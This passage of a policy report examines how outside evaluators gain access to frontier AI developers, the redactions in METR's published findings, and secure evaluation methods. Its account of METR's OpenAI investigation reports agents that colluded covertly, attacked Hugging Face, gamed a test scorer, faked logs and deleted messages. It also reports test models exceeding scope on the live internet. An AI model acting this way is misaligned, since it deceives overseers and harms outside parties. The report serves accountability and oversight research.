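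Whoever is right, the uncertainty hurts embedded evaluators, because an employee who is unsure what counts as sensitive has a strong reason to tell them as little as possible. A written rule about what staff may share with each assessor would protect both sides and work better than just a list of who may speak.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and in November it named METR as one of four assessors, though with the narrower scope.

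### Who picks the evaluators, and who pays them

Both companies chose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts are concerned about how this affects the evaluators' independence. OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on site. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are ordinary grounds for restricting access to trade secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out well-informed critics. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

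Transluce accepts no money for its pilot, and METR takes none for its evaluations. Unlike commercial auditors, they therefore don't risk losing a fee when they report something embarrassing about a company.

An evaluator can still lose access, which may matter more to a safety organisation than money. Anthropic will decide whether to give SecureBio more access after seeing SecureBio's review. Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it settles the details of its second, deeper assessment with OpenAI. This matters even if neither organisation softens its report, because readers will know that a harsh one could lead to less access. The companies could remove the problem by settling the terms of the next assessment before the current report is finished.

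Goodfire's financial interest may be larger. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners want more than a quick sale, but a company that OpenAI considered buying, and that now works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, is poorly placed to vouch for OpenAI to the public.

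### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI's terms for limiting what assessors could see. She told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four, presumably Apollo and Transluce, seemed able to talk to employees. None of them had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She asked the reader to imagine an employee without Slack who could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues. Korbak called Altman's original phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

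Messages matter because they show what people thought before they knew an outsider would ask. A final test report may record that a model passed, while the messages show that two engineers doubted the test. Slack also contains personal remarks and much about unreleased products, so OpenAI could reasonably refuse full access but still open the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents.

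Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide much of what was investigated or set different terms for each assessor. The second complaint is weaker than the first because Apollo's search for subversion and Transluce's review of test quality need different material. Identical terms would give one of them too much or the other too little.

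OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. The reply is partly fair, since this work is new and OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to deepen theirs. But evaluators had offered guidance before the announcement. METR published its proposal in October, and the AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its own. Anthropic's terms with METR had been public for a month. Altman had also set a standard for OpenAI by using the word "employee".

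OpenAI linked the November arrangements to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and he read the omission as a sign of retreat from that stronger promise. He still welcomed the arrangements because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI has given outsiders far more access than it did for most pre-release tests, but its terms still don't let evaluators find what nobody thought to show them. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to allowing that.

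OpenAI's arrangements had barely begun by early December, and Transluce's staff were still due to start. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The first came out five days after METR's embedded access was announced, so METR had probably done much of the work before the announcement.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but none of the three is known to have hosted evaluators in its offices. According to METR's *Featured Research*, xAI has given METR access and tokens for its work. The Accord sets no minimum for what an auditor may see, so the three companies could meet it while giving auditors far less access than Anthropic gives METR.

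## What have evaluators found with deep access, and what could they not publish?

The evaluators who moved into Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 have had little time to produce results. Two investigations that METR carried out under separate agreements better show what outsiders learn when a company opens its records, and how much of it they can publish. In August, METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. On 5 November, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigators say that OpenAI removed little that mattered to the August conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

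### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate cases where AI agents act against people's intentions. It agreed terms with OpenAI the next day, and its team arrived that evening. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August.

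The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether copies of the models worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. Six closely match questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the team read date from the final week, so the investigators could describe that week closely but couldn't say whether it was typical. The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's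 systems after 13 July.

METR had asked for more in its July proposal. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would include searching the training data for similar incidents. For an even more thorough one, METR suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Such work would take far longer than six days.

### How three people read 1,300 transcripts

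The agents had turned part of a shared software store into a message board, and OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of its contents, about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with the two letters that the agents used to mark their messages. Many of these were fragments of files, and together they made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the other 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate communication.

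The second source was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These showed how attackers behaved, but not what share of the agents became attackers, because agents that stayed out would rarely match the search. After the investigators described the gaps in their data in a draft report, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for any contact with the board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

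The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If the average were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one. Reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI allowed the team 40 million tokens a minute at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. On the same assumption about length, one pass through every transcript would take 65 minutes at the first limit and less than seven at the last, so the team could ask a new question about the whole collection many times a day. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $22,000 per investigator per day on site, which few university groups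 could pay.

OpenAI provided the records and the tool for reading them, and the tool's speed depended on OpenAI. The company also had to switch off anti-hacking filters that had at first obstructed the analysis.

METR also found that the tool's analysis agents were often biased toward the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest on an unreleased research model. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label. The analysis agent did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

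The analysis agents also made more ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data in preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to follow and could only check in places. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also judged that it could not have done the investigation in the time available without the agents.

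Some checks did not depend on the agents' judgement. The team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if the team had matched every message, the 3/n rule would allow up to 3% of them to come from agents outside the collection. The team also reconstructed when each action had happened, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so the team could test its method.

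The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but had no direct access to the company's systems, so they had to ask for each data set. They could not access the research model behind most of the attack because, according to OpenAI, the company had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from it too.

### What the investigators concluded, and what they could not check

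About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been less interested in stealing the test's answers than in learning how its automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks had no valid solution, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the others.

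An evaluator with only black-box access could not have found this, because the evidence was in the logs and the raw reasoning, which only the company had. Someone can question a single copy of a model for weeks without learning what 1,200 copies do when they find a way to communicate.

Even so, the investigators could not assume the logs were accurate or complete. Agents had faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every fake the team found was a small, obvious test, but a careful one would be harder to spot, and the automated search missed at least one fake that the team knew about. Agents had also tried to delete messages from the board. METR saw no attempt succeed and thinks it unlikely that the record had materially changed, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's systems.

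Most transcripts were missing some activity, and METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. METR does not know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also could not confirm that OpenAI had chosen the right start date, which the company based on the first time a model gained administrator access to the shared store.

These large gaps affect some conclusions more than others. The count of agents who joined would hardly change if 5% of the transcripts were missing. The account of the agents' motives is weaker because it rests on examples that a sympathetic AI reader picked out.

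OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR replaced others with labeled paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

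OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR stands by its substantive claims, but acknowledges that while drafting it knew such a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. METR deserves credit for the admission. No statement about redactions can solve this problem, because an evaluator may soften a sentence before the company asks.

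### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

In its second investigation, METR examined whether AI is speeding up AI development, which could make dangerous abilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the project began well before the company's embedded evaluators and is separate from them.

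Anthropic provided far more than test scores. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them
- historical records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and of the computing power it used
- staff numbers, and which employees the company credited with which advances
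- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic set a wide scope beforehand but excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, the company withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

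Two Anthropic researchers helped METR extensively, meeting its team often, collecting data and carrying out analysis. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring the acceleration. Without them, an outside team might have spent weeks working out what each data set meant. But METR therefore relied on the company's own experts to prepare some of the evidence it used to check the company.

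### What "1.9 times" means

METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025:

index points gained per year since October 2025 / index points gained per year before = 1.9

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year's progress would previously have taken nearly two years.

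METR also made the broader judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project share this view, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within the team.

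Deep access changed the estimate less than one might expect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Both figures lie well inside METR's interval. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

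The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training computing faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, and stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic is now moving at twice the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be:

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

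METR's concern about the result therefore depends almost entirely on the 80% figure. If the true share were 30%, the company would still be moving at 1.7 times the old rate without AI's help, and the case that AI is speeding up its own development would be much weaker.

In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence of AI's contribution, because staff gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had made a similar complaint in May about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

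METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and more of the research may soon run automatically.

METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion. Its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. An evaluator with two weeks would probably have stopped at an earlier understanding.

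### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it did so extensively. METR responded with a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the opening of its report, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that this table, or an explanation elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

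The next table compares what the public learned on each subject with what METR, Mowshowitz and press reports describe as missing.

| Subject | What the public learned | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval, and METR's broader judgement | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Cause | Mostly AI; not faster growth in training computing | Details of what is driving it |
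| Obstacles in the next 12 months | METR saw no serious ones, with low confidence | The analysis of individual obstacles |
| Data supplied | A summary list | The detailed description |
| Interviews | About 15, with key staff | The sensitive topics that METR could not raise |

The first four rows concern things that METR saw and could not pass on. In the last row, METR itself is in the dark.

Readers lose the most when the removed evidence is hard to interpret. METR writes that much of this material had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. Readers could reasonably take METR's word for what clear evidence showed, but other experts might have reached a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, given what is at stake.

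### The right to say what is missing

An evaluator that cannot mention redactions can leave readers worse off than if it had published nothing, because they cannot tell whether the company removed crucial evidence. In both investigations METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. At Anthropic it could also publish its high-level conclusions about risk freely, although the company could redact the evidence for them.

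Such a statement is useful only if it varies between reports. In May 2026 METR reported on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything else important to METR's conclusions. METR used nearly the same sentence in August but could not use it in November, so a reader of all three reports can see that the November one is unusual.

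| METR's work | Work ended | Published | What the public received | METR on removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 16 August | 26 August | A report with 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, instead of more than 100 | Nothing else important, except where noted |
| Tests of internal monitoring (OpenAI) | 11 August | 22 October | A broad summary of a 61-page report | – |
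| Acceleration of research (Anthropic) | 29 October | 5 November | A reduced version of a report of about 100 pages | Most of the most informative evidence |

The results of the monitoring tests took 72 days to become public, compared with ten days and seven for the others. OpenAI may have wanted time to fix the vulnerabilities the tests exposed. The EU's Code of Practice limits such delays to 30 business days in most cases, and this one lasted 52 weekdays. But that promise concerns tests of models on the market, so it probably doesn't cover a test of a company's internal controls.

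Anthropic's three tiers determine how freely each embedded evaluator may publish. OpenAI sets separate terms for each assessor, and its process for confirming informal findings, called attestation, affects what gets published. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, the assessor can ask OpenAI to confirm it. Readers can rely more on a confirmed fact than on a rumour. But if publication depends on confirmation, OpenAI can keep the fact out of the report by not replying.

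The August report uses such statements better. METR could not check how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so it reported the selection method as something OpenAI "stated". Readers can see who made each claim, and OpenAI would be accountable for a false one.

Reuters reported that both companies had sought control over what outside evaluators publish. The terms suggest that each got a good deal of it. Even so, evaluators have published harsh verdicts. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of the staff survey and the rigour of the overall argument, which left out the possibility of substantial acceleration.

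METR has also used its access to compare what a company tells the public with what it knows. For a review in October 2025, METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the redactions. It also read the public and private versions of the August 2026 risk report, and published a separate review of it on the same day as the acceleration estimate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way. METR could not have found this by testing the model, and Anthropic allowed it to publish the finding.

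SecureBio's pilot review also became public, although evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. Its publication doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a damaging review from an organisation with less standing than METR.

### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had redacted a lot and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He explained that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said the company was still assessing the decision.

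The second reason is serious. If a particular training method accounts for much of the acceleration, a rival that learns of it could copy it within months, and no one could take the information back. Even a ranked list of causes would help competitors decide where to spend their money. They already have a hint from METR's conclusion that AI drives most of the speedup.

The argument is less convincing for evidence that gives the size of an effect but not how to produce it. Knowing how METR's staff divided over the estimate, or how far the internal surveys disagreed with the benchmark scores, would not help a developer train a better model. The sources don't show whether Anthropic removed evidence of this kind, so readers can't tell how narrowly it applied its reason for removing material.

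Both reasons could also justify the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a given cut. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and had commercial grounds to guard its methods whether or not they were dangerous. A company hiding an embarrassment could offer the same explanation. METR saw the full text and would know, but it may only describe the redactions, not reveal what was removed.

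Outside checking might have mattered in this case. After reading the report, Cotra, who did not describe herself as one of its authors, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic promised its own analysis, including where it stands against that policy. If the company's analysis and the evaluator's disagree, the public will have both interpretations but little of the underlying evidence.

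Redacted material can be checked without being published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. He suggests that Congress demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A second group of experts could also read the 100 pages under the same duty of secrecy and publish only whether it reached the same estimate as METR. That would give competitors no new technical details, and it would test how METR got from ambiguous evidence to "about twice", which readers now have to take on trust.

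## How far do security and trade secrets justify limits on access?

Anthropic withheld the details of its speedup so that rivals could not copy them. Developers give similar reasons for limiting what evaluators see. They fear that an outsider will leak a model's weights, pass training methods to a competitor, expose customers' data, or run a test that does damage outside the laboratory. All of these have happened in some form, so the question is how much access a developer must refuse to prevent them.

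### Losses that have already happened

In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the leak as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from a taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The leak is a strong argument against sending out copies of a closed model, but it gives little reason to stop evaluators from examining a model that stays on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues pointed out that evaluators can still do white-box work there.

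Training methods are harder to protect, because people can memorise them. In 2025 US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. He was an insider, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry embedded evaluators could steal secrets for a rival. In October 2026 the measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

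Employees also know these secrets and can leave for a rival, but they work for one developer at a time, while METR works with several competitors at once. METR therefore sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which restricts information to certain people inside the organisation (METR, 2026). A rule limiting each organisation to one laboratory would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. METR had agreements with both by November, so any such rule presumably applied to individuals.

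The nearest example of customer data being stolen through a trusted outsider comes from outside AI evaluation. In 2025 attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records. An evaluator with an account on a developer's systems is also a trusted outsider, and thieves do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and ran up a large bill on public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake.

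### Tests that reached the open internet

Two incidents in July 2026 gave developers a newer objection. OpenAI (2026) described both in a post on 4 August.

The UK's AI Security Institute was testing whether models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden "flag". It gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the filters that block hacking requests. It told them which networks to attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. Three days into the test, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Sol had reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside services, and put attack code on a server that anyone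 on the internet could reach. The attack did not work, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Irregular, a security company, told the models in its hacking challenges that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One challenge had a fictional target whose name matched a real web address, so the model broke into the real website, where it found and used login credentials.

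In both cases, the evaluators left gaps in the test environments they ran, but none of them stole or leaked a secret. OpenAI's own supposedly isolated test, from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, failed more seriously. These incidents justify strict rules for any test that combines weak safeguards with a possible route to the internet, whoever runs it, but they don't justify showing evaluators fewer documents.

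This post set no new rules for outside testing, though it is the source of reports that OpenAI tightened them in August. In it, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how evaluators report incidents. Reporting needed attention because the institute discovered the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI did start to introduce stricter requirements that summer, but for its own research. It now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model.

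### Risk ratings and the "minimum necessary"

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most capable models, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". It says developers should protect training data and weights, and assessors must show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. For open-ended testing, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, though a version with limited safety training could help.

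Developers can reasonably ask evaluators for proof of security before granting access, given METR's stolen key. The "minimum necessary" is a worse test, because the developer usually decides what is necessary and an evaluator can't argue for access to a document it doesn't know exists. METR's understanding of Anthropic's research kept changing as it received more detail, so a minimum set on the first day would probably have allowed too little access.

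Hurel and colleagues argue about risk more precisely by rating how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings; a dash means they saw no link.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
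| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Even queries carry some risk of theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, as OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. But a developer already sells query access to the public, so a vetted evaluator adds very little to that risk. The ratings describe kinds of access and don't measure how much risk an evaluator adds.

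The last column is the same in every row, so refusing deeper access would do little about stolen credentials. Cheap measures would help a lot, and Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts limited to what the work requires, and credentials that expire automatically.

The ratings are expert judgements from three online workshops and consultations with 39 people in all. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The study does not cover access by regulators. It concludes that developers should match protections to each evaluation instead of imposing blanket restrictions.

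### Five ways to examine a model without taking it away

With a remote interface, the evaluator logs in to the developer's server using a key that works for one evaluation and expires when it ends. The evaluator sends a prompt or requests token probabilities or activations, and the server runs the model and returns the results.

The developer can also limit how much data leaves its server. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and the server sends out at most one gigabyte a day. A thief who got the server to return weights would need 1,000 days to copy them all. But the same limit would obstruct evaluators who study activations. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 values of two bytes for every token, the activations come to two megabytes per token. An evaluator could download activations for only 500 tokens a day, less than a page of text, so the analysis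 has to run on the developer's systems.

One solution is for the evaluator to write a program that the developer runs on the evaluator's behalf. The evaluator tests the program on invented records. The developer checks that it doesn't copy anything it shouldn't, runs it on the real data inside its own systems, inspects the output and sends back only the results. A program could train a classifier on a terabyte of activations and return a single accuracy figure, or count how many customer conversations set off an alarm without anyone outside the company reading them.

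The evaluator travels to the developer and, in a supervised room, reads documents or works on a computer with no internet connection while an employee watches. The evaluator leaves with only the notes the developer has checked. This suits a small number of very sensitive documents, such as a description of a model's architecture, but works badly for interviews because staff would have to speak in front of a colleague.

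An evaluator with a company laptop gets an account much like an employee's. The evaluator can search internal records, run experiments and ask staff questions, while the developer can record activity on the machine and shut it off. METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware. Before that team began, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with staff available to answer questions (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the risk report he was checking.

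A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program without letting the machine's operator see inside. Irregular, which has published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, explains that the model works on readable data and weights inside the enclave while both stay invisible from outside. An evaluation could proceed as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program, and both inspect it.
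2. The chip loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it, using a secret key that nobody can extract. This step is called remote attestation.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it inspected.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the verified enclave can read them.
5. The model answers inside the enclave, the program scores the answers, and only the agreed results come out.

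| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the evaluator must trust | Speed | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote interface | The evaluator will guard its key | The server runs the right model and returns true values | Fast, with the evaluator's own tools | Whatever the interface offers; no documents or staff |
| Code sent to the data | Its own check will catch code that smuggles data out | The developer runs the code on complete, genuine records | Slow, with a review for each question | Exact answers to questions the evaluator already has |
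| Supervised room | The evaluator will keep quiet about what it remembers | The developer has put everything relevant in the room | Slow; office hours and unfamiliar tools | The most secret documents, but guarded conversation |
| Company laptop | The evaluator will respect limits that the laptop can't enforce | The company won't read its searches and drafts | Fast after the first few days | The greatest: records, staff and experiments |
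| Secure enclave | The chip and the agreed program | The same, and that the developer loaded the right model | Slow to set up, and again whenever the program changes | In trials so far, questions and answers |

Review delays limit what an evaluator can learn. If the developer takes two days to review each program, an evaluation of 20 business days has time for only ten questions that build on one another, whereas an evaluator running the programs on a laptop might ask ten in a morning.

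Enclaves don't remove the need for trust either. *Attestable Audits* (2025) cites known attacks on the hardware, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that the developer loaded the same model it sells. The program could also fingerprint the model's weights, but the evaluator would then need a fingerprint from the public service to compare it with.

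### The evaluator's questions are secret too

Evaluators who use an ordinary interface have to send their questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can keep them. The developer could then block those questions or train the model on them, which could also happen by accident if old logs end up in new training data. Suppose a model answers 10% of dangerous prompts harmfully, and the developer teaches it to refuse 80% of the prompts in the evaluator's set. When the evaluator next uses that set, the measured rate will be 2%, although the rate on fresh prompts may still be close to 10%.

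*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations need to protect the privacy of both the developer and the evaluator, and that current methods protect the evaluator's especially poorly. Some disclosure is useful, since a developer can hardly fix a fault without seeing a prompt that triggers it. An evaluator could share some of its test prompts after an evaluation and keep the rest for the next model.

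Zero data retention is one way to keep an evaluator's questions confidential. The developer promises to delete each prompt and answer from its servers once the answer is sent, so that it can't train on them and its staff can't read them later. But the questions still pass through the developer's machines in readable form, and the evaluator can't confirm that the developer has deleted them.

Zero data retention also conflicts with security. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log and review evaluators' sessions to prevent theft. A developer that keeps no records would struggle to notice that someone had stolen an evaluator's key. The European Commission can order a company to switch off logging, but private evaluators have to negotiate for this.

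### Trials on a real model

Enclaves can ease this conflict because they hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data held by someone else, ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the partners used NVIDIA H100 chips to test an open-source model on a set of biology questions. That model stood in for Anthropic's own, so the trial put none of Anthropic's secrets at risk.

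On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of one of its proprietary Gemini models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from unpublished sets belonging to Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. AVERI also took part. This time the owners of the questions, as well as the developer, had confidential material to protect.

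The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended on the chip and the attestation to keep Google out. All the published accounts come from participants. An attempt by an independent security team to break the system would be better evidence of its security than their descriptions.

The trial also used only black-box access, with questions going into the model and the program scoring its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a next step, an enclave with an interface that returns signals from a model's internals without revealing its weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much could leak. Nobody is known to have tried this design on a closed commercial model. The US government's CAISI has agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

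Developers have their own reason to pay for enclaves, which Irregular notes can help protect model weights from highly skilled thieves, including states. A company that already runs its models in enclaves for that purpose could give evaluators access through them at much lower cost.

### Which limits remain justified

Developers are right to refuse evaluators a copy of the weights, and evaluators lose little without one. The risk of theft is a poor reason to refuse access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning on the developer's own machines, where capped outputs and expiring keys already reduce that risk. Building an interface for this access takes engineering time, which is a real obstacle, but developers shouldn't present it as a security concern.

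Developers can also withhold customer data for most purposes. If the evaluator needs to know how often something happened, a program can count the cases without showing the evaluator the data. For tests of hacking, a developer can reasonably insist on a sealed network whenever safeguards are off. This makes the tests less realistic, but the evaluator could recover much of the realism by stocking the network with the tools a real attacker would download.

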